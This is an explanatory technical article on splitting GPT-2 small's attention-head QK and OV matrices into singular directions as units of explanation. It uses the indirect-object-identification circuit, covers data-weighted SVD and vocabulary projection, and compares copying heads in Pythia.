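# Low-rank subspaces of attention heads as units of explanation: splitting QK and OV circuits into directions

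## What are QK and OV circuits, and what would a unit smaller than a head be?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and attention heads are the parts of it that move information between words. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a network's weights and activity, what procedure it follows. They have mostly treated the head as the smallest unit of explanation, describing one head as copying names, for example, and another as detecting repeats. But a head can be described by two matrices: the QK matrix determines which words the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what information it copies from them. Both matrices have low rank, which means that they respond to only a small part of the space they act on, and both can be split into simpler pieces that each involve just one pair of directions. The open question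 is whether these pieces are better units of explanation than whole heads.

### The residual stream and a head's four matrices

Much of the work on this question uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and papers label the heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. For every token (a word or a piece of one), the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result to it, so a head in layer 9 can use what a head in layer 3 added, unless a layer in between has deleted it.

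Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, as a row of 768 numbers. The head's matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are each 768 by 64, and they shrink that row to a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers apiece. The output matrix $W_O$ is 64 by 768 and expands 64 numbers back to 768. To settle how much position $i$ attends to position $j$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key. It divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and a softmax turns all the scores for position $i$ into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by $W_O$ and adds the result to the stream at $i$. Leaving out the scaling and the softmax, that is

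$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i\,W_Q W_K^\top\,x_j^\top \qquad\qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\;x_j\,W_V W_O$$

$W_Q$ only ever turns up multiplied by $W_K^\top$, and $W_V$ only ever turns up multiplied by $W_O$. The QK matrix is the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ and the OV matrix is the product $W_V W_O$. As a way to run the model, multiplying by these big products would be, in Elhage and colleagues' phrase, "horribly inefficient". As a way to understand it they are much better, because they drop the arbitrary bookkeeping inside the head. (Strictly, a QK or OV "circuit" in that paper also has the token embeddings and output weights multiplied in at the ends, so that it runs from tokens to tokens. Later authors often just mean the matrix.)

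The QK and OV matrices do separate jobs, as a thought experiment from Elhage and colleagues shows. If we run an attention-only model once, record where every head attends, and run it again with those attention weights frozen, the output is a linear function of the input tokens, and the OV matrices do all the remaining computation. The QK side is harder to analyze because the scores pass through a softmax. Adding the same amount to every score for position $i$ leaves the attention weights unchanged, so a contribution to a score matters only if it raises one token's score relative to the others. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) build their method around this fact in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*.

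GPT-2 small has bias terms and normalises each vector before it enters a head. Most authors fold both into the weights or the inputs, up to a scale factor that varies by token. Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns rather than rows, which turns $W_V W_O$ into $W_O W_V$ and swaps the input and output sides of the matrix, so readers need to transpose the matrices when comparing papers that use different conventions.

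### Why the rank is at most 64, and what one term does

Each product is a 768 by 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, but its rank, the number of independent directions it can output, is at most 64. The OV matrix has this limit because it reduces every vector to 64 numbers before $W_O$ maps the result back to 768 dimensions. The QK matrix has the same limit because the query and the key are each 64 numbers long. The OV matrix also maps at least 704 independent input directions to zero, so adding them to an attended token doesn't change what the head copies from it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) point out in *Talking Heads* that this leaves a much smaller space to search for whatever the head reads and writes. The figure of 64 is only an upper limit, and *SVD-Attention* (2026) starts from the question of whether real inputs use all 64 dimensions.

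A rank-one matrix is a column times a row, $u v^\top$. Multiplying a vector $x$ by it gives $v$ scaled by the number $x u$, which measures how much of the direction $u$ there is in $x$. Any matrix of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ such terms. The weights already give one such sum for the OV matrix, since it equals column $k$ of $W_V$ times row $k$ of $W_O$, added up over the 64 values of $k$.

Unfortunately that sum is nothing special. Scramble the 64 internal coordinates with any invertible matrix, unscramble them in $W_O$, and you get 64 different terms with exactly the same total and exactly the same model behaviour. Elhage and colleagues put this by saying that queries, keys and values have no privileged basis. So the maths guarantees that a head splits into rank-one pieces but doesn't pick the pieces. Someone has to choose a rule. The usual one is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which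 gives perpendicular directions sorted by strength. Under that rule, with $\sigma_k$ for the strength of term $k$ and $u_k$, $v_k$ for its two unit-length directions, the two matrices act like this:

$$x_j W_V W_O = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_j u_k)\,v_k^\top \qquad\qquad x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i u_k)(x_j v_k)$$

(Each matrix has its own $\sigma$, $u$ and $v$; the letters are the same only out of habit.)

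For an OV term, $u_k$ is the direction that the head reads from the attended token, and $v_k$ is the direction that it writes. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which applies this decomposition to the image-and-text model CLIP, interprets the directions the same way, with $\sigma_k$ as the gain between them. A QK term multiplies one number from the query token by one from the key token and writes nothing. If $u_k$ measured "a name should come next" and $v_k$ measured "this token is a name", the term would increase attention from tokens that should be followed by a name to tokens that are names. It is easy to forget, when labeling a QK direction, that the term would increase attention just as much if both numbers were negative, because their product would still be positive.

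A sub-head unit is one such term, or a small group of terms that together span a subspace. Other units are possible, including rank-one pieces that researchers find by optimisation and that need not be perpendicular.

### The running example: who gets the drink?

It helps to judge these units on a behaviour that whole heads already explain well. The standard choice is indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on prompts like "While Mary and John were working at the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They built the prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and used both orders of the names. Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. Across 100,000 examples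 the difference averages 3.56, and the right name scores higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, probably because there the right name has to score higher than every other token, not just "John".

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven groups. Three of the groups carry most of the story.

At the second "John", duplicate-token head 3.0 attends to the first "John" and writes a signal that the token is a repeat. At the final word "to", the inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John" and move that signal into the residual stream at "to", where it changes the queries of the name mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The name movers copy the earlier names they attend to, and the inhibition signal makes them attend mostly to "Mary" (with an average weight of 0.59).

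Inhibition acts on the name movers' QK circuits, while their OV matrices copy the names. To test the copying, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name early in the model, multiplied it by a name mover's OV matrix and converted the result to token scores. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### Ablation and patching

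Both the head roles above and the later claims about directions rest on two kinds of experiment.

Ablation removes a part's contribution. The crude version sets the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later layers rely on the part's average output roughly as a constant. They instead replaced each head's output with its mean over similar prompts that contain three unrelated names, which removes the information about who did what but keeps the grammar. Patching replaces a part's output with the value it takes on one other chosen prompt. In plain activation patching, the model then recomputes everything downstream. Path patching lets the change travel only from the chosen head to chosen receivers and holds the other heads at their original values. Wang and colleagues used it to identify 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the heads that directly raise the right answer's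 logit, and then found the four inhibition heads by patching into the name movers' queries.

Ablation and patching also work on a single direction. Setting $\sigma_k$ to zero ablates term $k$, and replacing the number $x_j u_k$ with its value on another prompt patches it.

### Why heads, and why not

Heads became the default unit for good reasons. The architecture defines their boundaries, so researchers don't have to choose them. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream, so an experimenter can delete one without changing the others in that layer. Using heads as units also worked in practice, since 26 of them explained most of a real behaviour.

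A whole head may be too large a unit of explanation because one head can do several jobs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of directions on the outputs of each attention layer of GPT-2 small, then inspected by hand the ten directions most closely tied to each of the 144 heads. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The estimate is subjective and depends on how broadly one describes a role, but even a much lower figure would be a problem for head-level explanations. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) argues that patching or ablating a whole head assumes that functions match the boundaries of components. If they don't, ablation can show that a head matters but not what it was doing, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*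 (2026) argues.

The IOI results hint at this. When Wang and colleagues patched the inhibition heads with outputs from prompts that kept the positions but changed the names, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the prompts kept the names but swapped the positions, it fell to −0.99, meaning the wrong name now had the higher logit. The inhibition heads therefore carry two separable signals, one about which name to avoid and a stronger one about which position to avoid. But the experiment patched all four heads together, so it doesn't show whether each head carries both signals or the signals are split between heads.

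The opposite worry is that one job spreads over many heads. When Wang and colleagues deleted all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because "backup" heads took over. Splitting heads into smaller pieces doesn't address this problem.

### Five tests for a cleaner unit

Papers in this area tend to call their units "cleaner" or "more fine-grained", terms that can cover five separate claims: the units are faithful to the model's computation, there are few of them, each has one describable role, each has a specific causal effect, and each keeps the same role on new prompts. A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

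Faithfulness is how closely a model restricted to the named parts reproduces the full model's output. Wang and colleagues kept 87% of the logit difference when they ablated every head outside their circuit. But a circuit can score well and still be incomplete. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came even closer to the full model, yet random deletions revealed its incompleteness far more easily than the full circuit's. A deliberate search also found heads in the full circuit whose removal left the circuit and model 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original logit difference.

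The size of an explanation depends on what we count as a part. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit contain up to 1,664 OV terms and as many QK terms. An explanation with 100 directions is far smaller than one with 26 heads if we count dimensions, but about four times longer if we count the parts a reader has to understand. To compare them fairly, we have to hold faithfulness fixed and state which count we are using.

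A part has a describable role if someone can say in a sentence what it responds to or writes, and can use that sentence to predict new cases. It is very easy to make up a story that fits a direction's strongest examples. Franco and colleagues guard against this by having one language model write the description and checking whether a judge can use it to tell the direction's top examples from random text.

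A part has a specific causal effect if ablating or patching it changes the behaviour that its description predicts and leaves other behaviour unchanged. Intervening on an inhibition direction, for instance, should shift the name movers' attention between "Mary" and "John" without damaging their ability to copy. A random direction of similar size is a sensible control. A small effect on the final answer may only mean that other components, such as the backup heads, compensated for the change.

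Whole heads often fail the last test, which is playing the same role on new prompts. IOI uses two induction heads, a well-known type that normally continues a repeated sequence, but in this circuit their output indicates the position of the first "John". Small changes to the prompt matter too. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions "Mary" a second time, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases. Franco and colleagues find that GPT-2 small's IOI circuit depends heavily on which name comes first, so a direction labeled using "Mary and John" prompts still has to be tested on "John and Mary" prompts.

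## How is a head's weight matrix split into directions?

The SVD extracts directions from a head's weights one at a time. For the OV matrix $M = W_V W_O$, the first input direction $u_1$ is the unit vector that $M$ stretches most. The result has length $\sigma_1$, the first singular value, and direction $v_1$. Repeating the search among directions perpendicular to $u_1$ gives $u_2$, $\sigma_2$ and $v_2$. The process continues until $M$ sends every remaining direction to zero, which happens after at most 64 rounds in GPT-2 small. The terms $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ add up exactly to $M$.

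For a QK matrix, the first round finds the pair of unit vectors, one on the query side and one on the key side, that together give the highest score.

The search only forces the $u_k$ to be perpendicular, but the $v_k$ come out perpendicular too. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ weren't, tilting $u_1$ slightly toward or away from $u_2$ would give a longer output, and $u_1$ wouldn't have been the most stretched direction after all. (Nothing guarantees that the features a model uses are perpendicular.)

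Software can compute the SVD of a head's OV matrix $W_V W_O$ without searching for directions or building the full 768 by 768 matrix. It can write $W_V = Q_1 R_1$ and $W_O^\top = Q_2 R_2$, where the columns of $Q_1$ and of $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are only 64 by 64. The SVD of the small matrix $R_1 R_2^\top$ gives the singular values. Multiplying its left singular vectors by $Q_1$ and its right singular vectors by $Q_2$ gives the directions in the residual stream.

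The main mathematical argument for the SVD is the Eckart–Young theorem, which shows that no matrix of rank $r$ is closer to $M$ than the sum of the first $r$ terms of the SVD. The largest error of this approximation on any input of length one is $\sigma_{r+1}$. Closeness here is measured as if all input directions were equally likely, which isn't true in real residual streams.

If the singular values all differ, each pair $u_k$, $v_k$ is determined up to a joint change of sign, though when two values are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can greatly change the individual directions. Flipping both signs leaves the matrix unchanged, because $(-u_k)(-v_k)^\top = u_k v_k^\top$, while flipping just one would change it. A label for $v_k$ alone, such as "writes toward names", is therefore incomplete, because the head usually writes $-v_k$ if attended tokens usually have a negative reading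 along $u_k$. *From Weights to Concepts* therefore uses the absolute value of the similarity when it compares singular vectors before and after fine-tuning. The same paper also describes each vector as a sum of concepts with non-negative weights, and there the sign matters more, since a sum that fits $v_k$ cannot fit $-v_k$. One remedy is to choose the sign that makes $x u_k$ positive on most of the tokens the head attends to.

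### Why researchers split the product

The SVD works on $W_Q$ or $W_V$ alone just as well, and as *SVD-Attention* notes, earlier compression methods decompose the query and key weights separately. For explanation this is a bad idea, because a head's internal coordinates are arbitrary. On the QK side, take any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $P$, and replace $W_Q$ by $W_Q P$ and $W_K$ by $W_K P^{-\top}$ (the transpose of the inverse). Then

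$$(W_Q P)(W_K P^{-\top})^\top = W_Q\,P P^{-1}\,W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

so every score and every attention weight stays the same, which *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states as a lemma. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the matching rule for $W_V$ and $W_O$. The biases have to follow along: *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the rule, which in row notation turns $b_Q$ into $b_Q P$ and $b_K$ into $b_K P^{-\top}$. (Rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by position, leave less of this freedom on the QK side.)

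An SVD of $W_V$ alone can rank directions differently in two equivalent versions of the same head. Suppose a head has two internal coordinates and a residual stream of four numbers, with axes $e_1$ to $e_4$. The columns of $W_V$ are $3e_1$ and $e_2$, and the rows of $W_O$ are $e_3$ and $e_4$. An SVD of $W_V$ ranks $e_1$ first, with strength 3. Dividing the first internal coordinate by 3, multiplying the second by 3, and undoing both in $W_O$ changes the columns of $W_V$ to $e_1$ and $3e_2$, so the same SVD now ranks $e_2$ first. The model is unchanged because the product $W_V W_O$ still maps $e_1$ to $3e_3$ and $e_2$ to $e_4$, so the product's SVD is also the same in both versions.

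Some properties of the factors don't depend on the choice of $P$. One is the span of the columns of $W_V$, which is the whole subspace the head can read. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes this distinction for comparisons between heads. The singular values of the product of two heads' raw key matrices depend on the arbitrary internal coordinates. Replacing each matrix with perpendicular unit vectors that have the same span removes this dependence.

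### Getting normalisation and biases into the matrix

A head in GPT-2 small receives the residual stream after layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the stream's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned shift. To get directions in the residual stream itself, researchers have to move as much of this as possible into the head's matrices. *From Weights to Concepts* describes the steps for CLIP, and they also apply to GPT-2 small, which, like CLIP, normalises before each block and before the output.

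To fold the normalisation into the head's weights, we first multiply row $m$ of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ by the $m$-th normalisation weight, and add the learned shift, multiplied by the original matrix, to the corresponding bias. We then subtract each column's average from that column in these three matrices, so that adding a constant to all 768 input coordinates doesn't change their output, just as it doesn't change the output of the normalisation. For $W_O$, we subtract each row's average from that row. This removes the part of the head's output along the all-ones direction, and loses nothing because every later component that reads the output would have removed that part anyway.

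A fixed matrix cannot include the division by the standard deviation, because the divisor differs from token to token. *From Weights to Concepts* leaves the division out because it changes a vector's length but not its direction. This works for finding $u_k$ and $v_k$, but not for computing attention on a real prompt, where each key has its own divisor and the divisors can change which token gets the higher score.

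Folding the learned weights into a head's matrix also affects the split, because stretching the coordinates changes which directions are perpendicular and which are strongest. Two papers can therefore report different first directions for the same head just because only one of them folded the weights.

Biases are the remaining obstacle, since adding a bias isn't a matrix multiplication. Ahmad and colleagues get around this by putting a constant 1 in front of every input, which turns 768 numbers into 769. The query times the key becomes $[1, x_i]\,W_{\text{aug}}^{QK}\,[1, x_j]^\top$, with

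$$W_{\text{aug}}^{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} b_Q b_K^\top & b_Q W_K^\top \\ W_Q b_K^\top & W_Q W_K^\top \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad W_{\text{aug}}^{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} b_V W_O + \tfrac{1}{H}\, b_O \\ W_V W_O \end{pmatrix}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads in the layer, which share the output bias $b_O$ equally. The constant survives the averaging step on the OV side because the attention weights sum to one. The augmented QK matrix still has rank at most 64, since it is the product of two matrices with 64 columns each, one of them transposed. The OV matrix can reach 65, because $b_O$ doesn't have to pass through the head's 64 numbers.

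Folding the biases into the matrix this way has drawbacks. A singular direction can mix the constant with content, and a direction that depends heavily on the constant writes nearly the same vector whatever token the head attends to. The size of the constant is also arbitrary. Appending a 10 instead of a 1 and dividing the bias entries by 10 changes the singular vectors but not what the model computes. On the QK side, the first column of the augmented matrix has no effect on attention, because its terms, $b_Q b_K^\top$ and $x_i W_Q b_K^\top$, are the same for every attended token $j$ and cancel in the softmax. The SVD doesn't account for this and may use a direction to represent that column. The only bias term that affects attention is $b_Q W_K^\top$, which raises some tokens' scores regardless of which token is attending.

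Franco and colleagues used the same constant-1 trick in an earlier method and then dropped it. They now leave $W_Q W_K^\top$ alone and add the bias to the token instead. If $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W_Q$, so that $W_Q^{+} W_Q$ is the identity, then

$$x_i W_Q + b_Q = (x_i + b_Q W_Q^{+})\,W_Q$$

and the keys work the same way. This requires the 64 columns of $W_Q$ to be independent, and numerically not too close to dependent. Franco and colleagues checked the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B and found it below 1,000 in all cases. For QK matrices their version seems preferable, since the directions then depend on the weights alone. The practical upshot for a reader is that "the first singular direction of head 9.6" isn't one fixed vector across the literature.

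### A strong direction the head barely uses

Take the small head from above again, whose OV matrix maps $e_1$ to $e_3$ with strength 3 and $e_2$ to $e_4$ with strength 1. Its SVD is easy to read off: $\sigma_1 = 3$ with $u_1 = e_1$ and $v_1 = e_3$, and $\sigma_2 = 1$ with $u_2 = e_2$ and $v_2 = e_4$. Suppose the attended token holds $(2, 5, 0, 0)$. Then

$$xM = 3 \cdot 2 \cdot e_3 + 1 \cdot 5 \cdot e_4 = (0, 0, 6, 5)$$

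The second term's singular value is a third of the first's, yet the second term contributes almost as much to this output. The first term accounts for 90% of the matrix's squared singular values (9 out of 10) but only 59% of the output's squared length (36 out of 61). On the input $(0, 5, 0, 0)$, the first term contributes nothing, so the best rank-one approximation of the matrix, which keeps only that term, outputs zero.

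A singular value measures how much the head would amplify a direction if that direction were present in the residual stream. How much the head uses the direction also depends on what the residual stream contains and where the head attends, as *From Weights to Concepts* acknowledges in a footnote.

The gap between gain and use can be large in real models. *SVD-Attention* ranks QK terms in two ways, by $\sigma_k$ alone and by

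$$I_k = \sigma_k \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(x u_k)\,\operatorname{Var}(x v_k)}$$

with the variances taken across the tokens of sample texts. In one test, each rule removed terms from layers 4 to 7 of RoBERTa-base, a language model that here had to find answers in news articles. The unmodified model scored 70.81 F1 (a measure of overlap with the right answer, out of 100). After the cut by singular value the score was 20.73, and after the cut by $I_k$ it was 59.77, even though the singular-value rule kept roughly ten more terms per head. On the image model ViT-B, by contrast, the two rankings never differed by more than 0.74 percentage points of accuracy. So singular values are sometimes an adequate guide to use, but nobody can tell from the weights alone when that is.

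The formula for $I_k$ can also assign zero importance to a term that changes attention. Suppose all queries have the same reading, say 1, while the keys have readings of 0 or 3. The term then raises the scores of the same tokens for every query, but $I_k$ is zero. Zero is correct when all keys have the same reading along $v_k$, because the term then adds the same amount to all of a query's scores and the softmax removes it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes roughly the first case in a small language model, where a query component that is always active pairs with a key component that responds to punctuation and brackets, drawing attention to those tokens.

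### Weighting the matrix by the data

Reranking keeps the same directions and only reorders them. A more thorough approach changes the matrix before splitting it. Let $C$ be the covariance of the head's inputs, a 768 by 768 table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together, and take the SVD of $C^{1/2} M$ instead of $M$. This is the right correction because, for inputs with mean zero and any approximation $M'$,

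$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert xM - xM' \rVert^2 = \lVert C^{1/2}(M - M') \rVert_F^2$$

where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries. The Eckart–Young theorem now applies to the average error on real inputs, not the error over all conceivable ones. If the first two coordinates in the small example are uncorrelated, with typical sizes 2 and 5, then $C^{1/2}M$ has singular values 6 and 5, matching what the head actually wrote. Had the second coordinate a typical size of 7, the order of the two terms would reverse.

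Multiplying each new left vector $a_k$ by $C^{-1/2}$ (leaving out any directions in which the data never vary) gives a decomposition of the original matrix. The resulting read directions $r_k = C^{-1/2} a_k$ are generally not perpendicular in the residual stream, but the readings $x r_k$ are uncorrelated across the data and each has variance one, so each singular value is the typical size of its term's contribution. The write directions remain perpendicular. They are the principal components of the vectors $xM$, the directions along which the head's possible outputs vary most.

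A QK matrix is weighted on both sides, giving $C_q^{1/2} M\,C_k^{1/2}$. The softmax argument suggests subtracting the mean only on the key side, because a constant key reading cancels in the softmax, whereas a constant query reading still favors some keys over others.

Weighting by the data can change how similar two heads look. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares the OV matrices of the heads in one layer, with and without weighting each axis by how much the data vary along it. Without the weighting, two heads involved in attending to the previous token look more alike than random matrices would, but with it they seem to write to quite different subspaces. The paper calls the effects in this comparison very weak, so it is better evidence that the choice of weighting matters than that either result is right.

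The directions now depend on the data. *AttSVD* (2026), a method for compressing a prompt's stored keys and values, weights the keys by the covariance of that prompt's queries, so each prompt gets its own basis. The paper describes its basis vectors as "singular directions, not named concepts". *From Weights to Concepts* uses no data, to keep a dataset's biases out of its explanations. That suits an inventory of what a head could copy, but unweighted singular values are weak evidence for what a head does on IOI prompts. Anyone using them for such a claim should also report at least the readings $x u_k$ on those prompts.

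### QK terms share one softmax

With the attention weights held fixed, each OV term adds its own vector to the head's output, and removing one leaves the others unchanged. QK terms can't be separated like this because they add up before the softmax.

Suppose one QK term gives two tokens the scores $(2, 0)$ and another gives them $(0, 1)$, after the usual scaling. The total is $(2, 1)$, and the attention to the first token is

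$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.73$$

Removing the second term changes the scores to $(2, 0)$, which raises the attention to the first token to 0.88. The second term had added nothing to the first token's score and had reduced the attention to it only by raising the other token's score.

The effect of a term on the attention pattern depends on the other terms present. Alone, the first term would give a pattern of 0.88 and 0.12, and the second 0.27 and 0.73. Averaging those patterns gives the first token a weight of 0.58, but its weight with both terms present is 0.73, and no fixed rule for mixing the patterns works in general. Adding a third term that scores the tokens $(6, 0)$ raises the first token's weight to 0.9991. Removing the $(0, 1)$ term then changes that weight by less than 0.001, compared with 0.15 without the third term.

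Researchers have to test QK directions on the full row of attention weights. Franco and colleagues do this by breaking the attention scores into contributions, each from one earlier component along one singular direction. They rank the contributions by their estimated effect on the attention weight, remove the top one, recompute the softmax over all tokens, and repeat until the weight on the chosen token falls below a threshold. This procedure is greedy, so it finds a small set of contributions whose removal lowers the weight enough, but not necessarily the smallest such set. Their earlier method used a linear function in place of the softmax, which they report let spurious components into the results.

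### Eigenvectors and copying

An older method splits a head's OV matrix $M$ into eigenvectors to answer the narrower question of whether the head copies what it reads. An eigenvector is a direction that $M$ multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$, so that $xM = \lambda x$. A positive eigenvalue means that the head copies the direction, and a negative one means that it writes the opposite of what it reads. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the OV circuit from tokens to tokens to look for copying heads.

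In the SVD, unlike in an eigendecomposition, the input and output directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ can point anywhere relative to each other. The matrix in the small example sends $e_1$ and $e_2$ to multiples of $e_3$ and $e_4$, and sends $e_3$ and $e_4$ to zero. It maps no vector to a nonzero multiple of itself, so all its eigenvalues are zero, and an eigenvalue analysis would suggest that the head does nothing. Its nonzero singular values, however, are 3 and 1. A head that reads "this token is a repeat" and writes "avoid this name" would look similar under both analyses, and inhibition heads need something of this kind.

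The SVD has the reverse weakness. A head that maps $e_1$ to $3e_1$ and a head that maps $e_1$ to $-3e_1$ both have a singular value of 3, although one copies and the other suppresses. To tell them apart, compare the read direction with the write direction: $u_k^\top v_k$ is $+1$ for the first head and $-1$ for the second, and flipping both signs leaves it unchanged. The two decompositions also agree on one total,

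$$\sum_k \lambda_k = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top v_k)$$

because both sides equal the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. So a positive sum of eigenvalues means that, weighted by strength, the head's read and write directions point the same way on balance.

Eigenvectors are awkward as units of explanation, though. They can be complex, they need not be perpendicular, and positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying for every input. The matrix with rows $(1, -10)$ and $(0, 1)$ has 1 as its only eigenvalue, but it turns $(1, 1)$ into $(1, -9)$, which has a negative dot product with $(1, 1)$.

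## What do the OV directions of a head copy or write?

An OV direction in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers that a person can't interpret directly. The usual way to interpret one is vocabulary projection, which compares the direction with the model's token vectors. The embedding matrix holds a vector $e_s$ for every input token $s$, and the unembedding matrix holds a vector $w_t$ for every output token $t$. (GPT-2 small uses the same 50,257 vectors for both.) The model scores $t$ by taking the dot product of $w_t$ with the final residual stream. Comparing the read direction $u_k$ with every $e_s$ and sorting the results gives the tokens that the head reads most strongly along that direction. Comparing the write direction $v_k$ with every $w_t$ gives the tokens that the write direction promotes.

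The two lists belong together. Suppose the attended token's residual stream holds nothing but its embedding, and no later layer changes what the head writes. Then, leaving out normalisation, attending fully to token $s$ changes the score of token $t$ by

$$e_s\,W_V W_O\,w_t^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(e_s u_k)(w_t v_k)$$

A term copies if the same tokens top both its read list and its write list. If the lists differ, the term translates, so reading a token from the read list promotes tokens from the write list. If the top of the read list matches the bottom of the write list, the term suppresses what it reads. For example, with $\sigma_k = 3$, a reading of 2 for "Mary" and a write score of 0.5 for "Mary", the term adds 3 to the score of "Mary". With a write score of −0.5, it subtracts 3. A researcher who prints only the write list, choosing the sign that gives more sensible words, could get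 the same list for the copying term and the suppressing term.

### Readable lists, mostly near the output

In *Traveling Words*, Molina (2023) traces this approach to Dar and colleagues (2022), who used the embedding matrix to interpret a transformer's weights as well as its activations. They also translated between the embedding spaces of different language models and joined parts of those models without further training. Millidge and Black (2022) then projected singular directions instead of the rows and columns of the weights and got more readable lists. That makes sense for OV matrices, because the singular directions of the product, unlike the rows of $W_O$, don't depend on the head's arbitrary internal coordinates.

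Millidge and Black worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. In head 22.10, most directions related to media, with separate ones for recordings, newspapers and Twitter. They judged the attention heads by eye, and their systematic counts cover only the MLP layers, the other main component of a transformer. They labeled 960 MLP directions by hand, requiring roughly 70–80% of the top tokens to share a theme. They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check the answers. GPT-3 found a theme in about 70–80% of these MLP directions, but this figure is not an estimate for OV directions.

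Molina tested the OV matrices of GPT-2 small in layers 0, 5 and 11, and listed tokens for both sides of each term. Molina chose the sign by comparing $(u_k, v_k)$ with $(-u_k, -v_k)$ and keeping the pair whose write direction came closest to any token. No head in layer 0 had a readable pattern, and only one did in layer 5, with directions that concerned politics and chemistry. In layer 11, nine of the twelve heads were readable. Head 11.11 copies, with similar tokens on both sides. Head 11.3 maps tokens to related ones about jobs and industries, such as "Dairy" to "USDA" (the US Department of Agriculture) and "trading" to "Sales". Other heads in the layer deal with places, personal names, gender words or punctuation.

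The formula above suggests one reason for the difference between layers. The write list assumes that nothing after the head changes its output, which is most nearly true in the last layer. The read list assumes that the attended token still looks like its embedding, which is most nearly true in the first. No head in a 12-layer model satisfies both assumptions. A head in the middle layers may also read and write information that no token represents, such as the IOI circuit's inhibition signal, which means roughly "avoid the name in the second position". An unreadable list for a middle-layer head is therefore only weak evidence that the direction is unimportant.

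Molina also ran whole OV matrices on the 100 most common English nouns. The procedure multiplies a noun's normalised embedding by the matrix, adds the result to the noun's original embedding, and looks up the nearest tokens. In layer 0, most heads returned the noun they started with, so "time" gave "time" and "Time". This doesn't show that the heads copy the noun, because the procedure adds the original embedding back in, and a head that wrote almost nothing would give the same result. In layer 11, most heads returned seemingly arbitrary tokens, yet the sum of all twelve preserved the noun. The heads with the largest outputs were mostly those that promote common tokens such as "the". So even where the directions are readable, keeping a word's meaning seems to depend on the whole layer.

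### Does the list match what the head does?

A token list is a guess about function, which can be checked by measuring the function separately. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for heads that influence whether a model repeats a false statement. A typical prompt is "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", and the model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". In GPT-2 small, heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 push the model most strongly toward the copied answer. The first three are the name movers of the IOI circuit, so they evidently copy other words as well as names.

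Heads 10.7 and 11.10 most favor the true answer, but apparently they suppress copying rather than recall facts, and do so whether or not the copied word is true. When Campregher and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by 10, the number of true answers rose from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. When they put the true answer in the first sentence, so that copying and recall agreed, the same intervention lowered the share of true answers to below 70%. The gain with the false word also depended on how easily the model could find the true answer elsewhere in the prompt. With attention multiplied by 10, the model answered correctly on 71% of prompts where the subject contains the answer and on 23% of the others.

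A head that copies the names of languages and one that suppresses them can have the same list of write-side tokens, so the list alone does not show whether a head copies or suppresses them.

The token lists in the study come from Pythia-6.9B, a larger model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Campregher and colleagues compare them with each head's effect on answers that are locations, languages or organizations:

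| Head | Measured effect | Tokens its directions bring up |
|---|---|---|
| 20.18 | favors the true answer, for locations and languages | locations and languages |
| 21.7 | favors the true answer, for organizations | food, clothing and hobbies |
| 15.17 | favors the copied answer in all three categories | little beyond grammar |
| 16.17 | favors the copied answer, for organizations | hard to interpret, no geography |
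| 19.31 | favors the copied answer, for locations and languages | some US geography, some materials |
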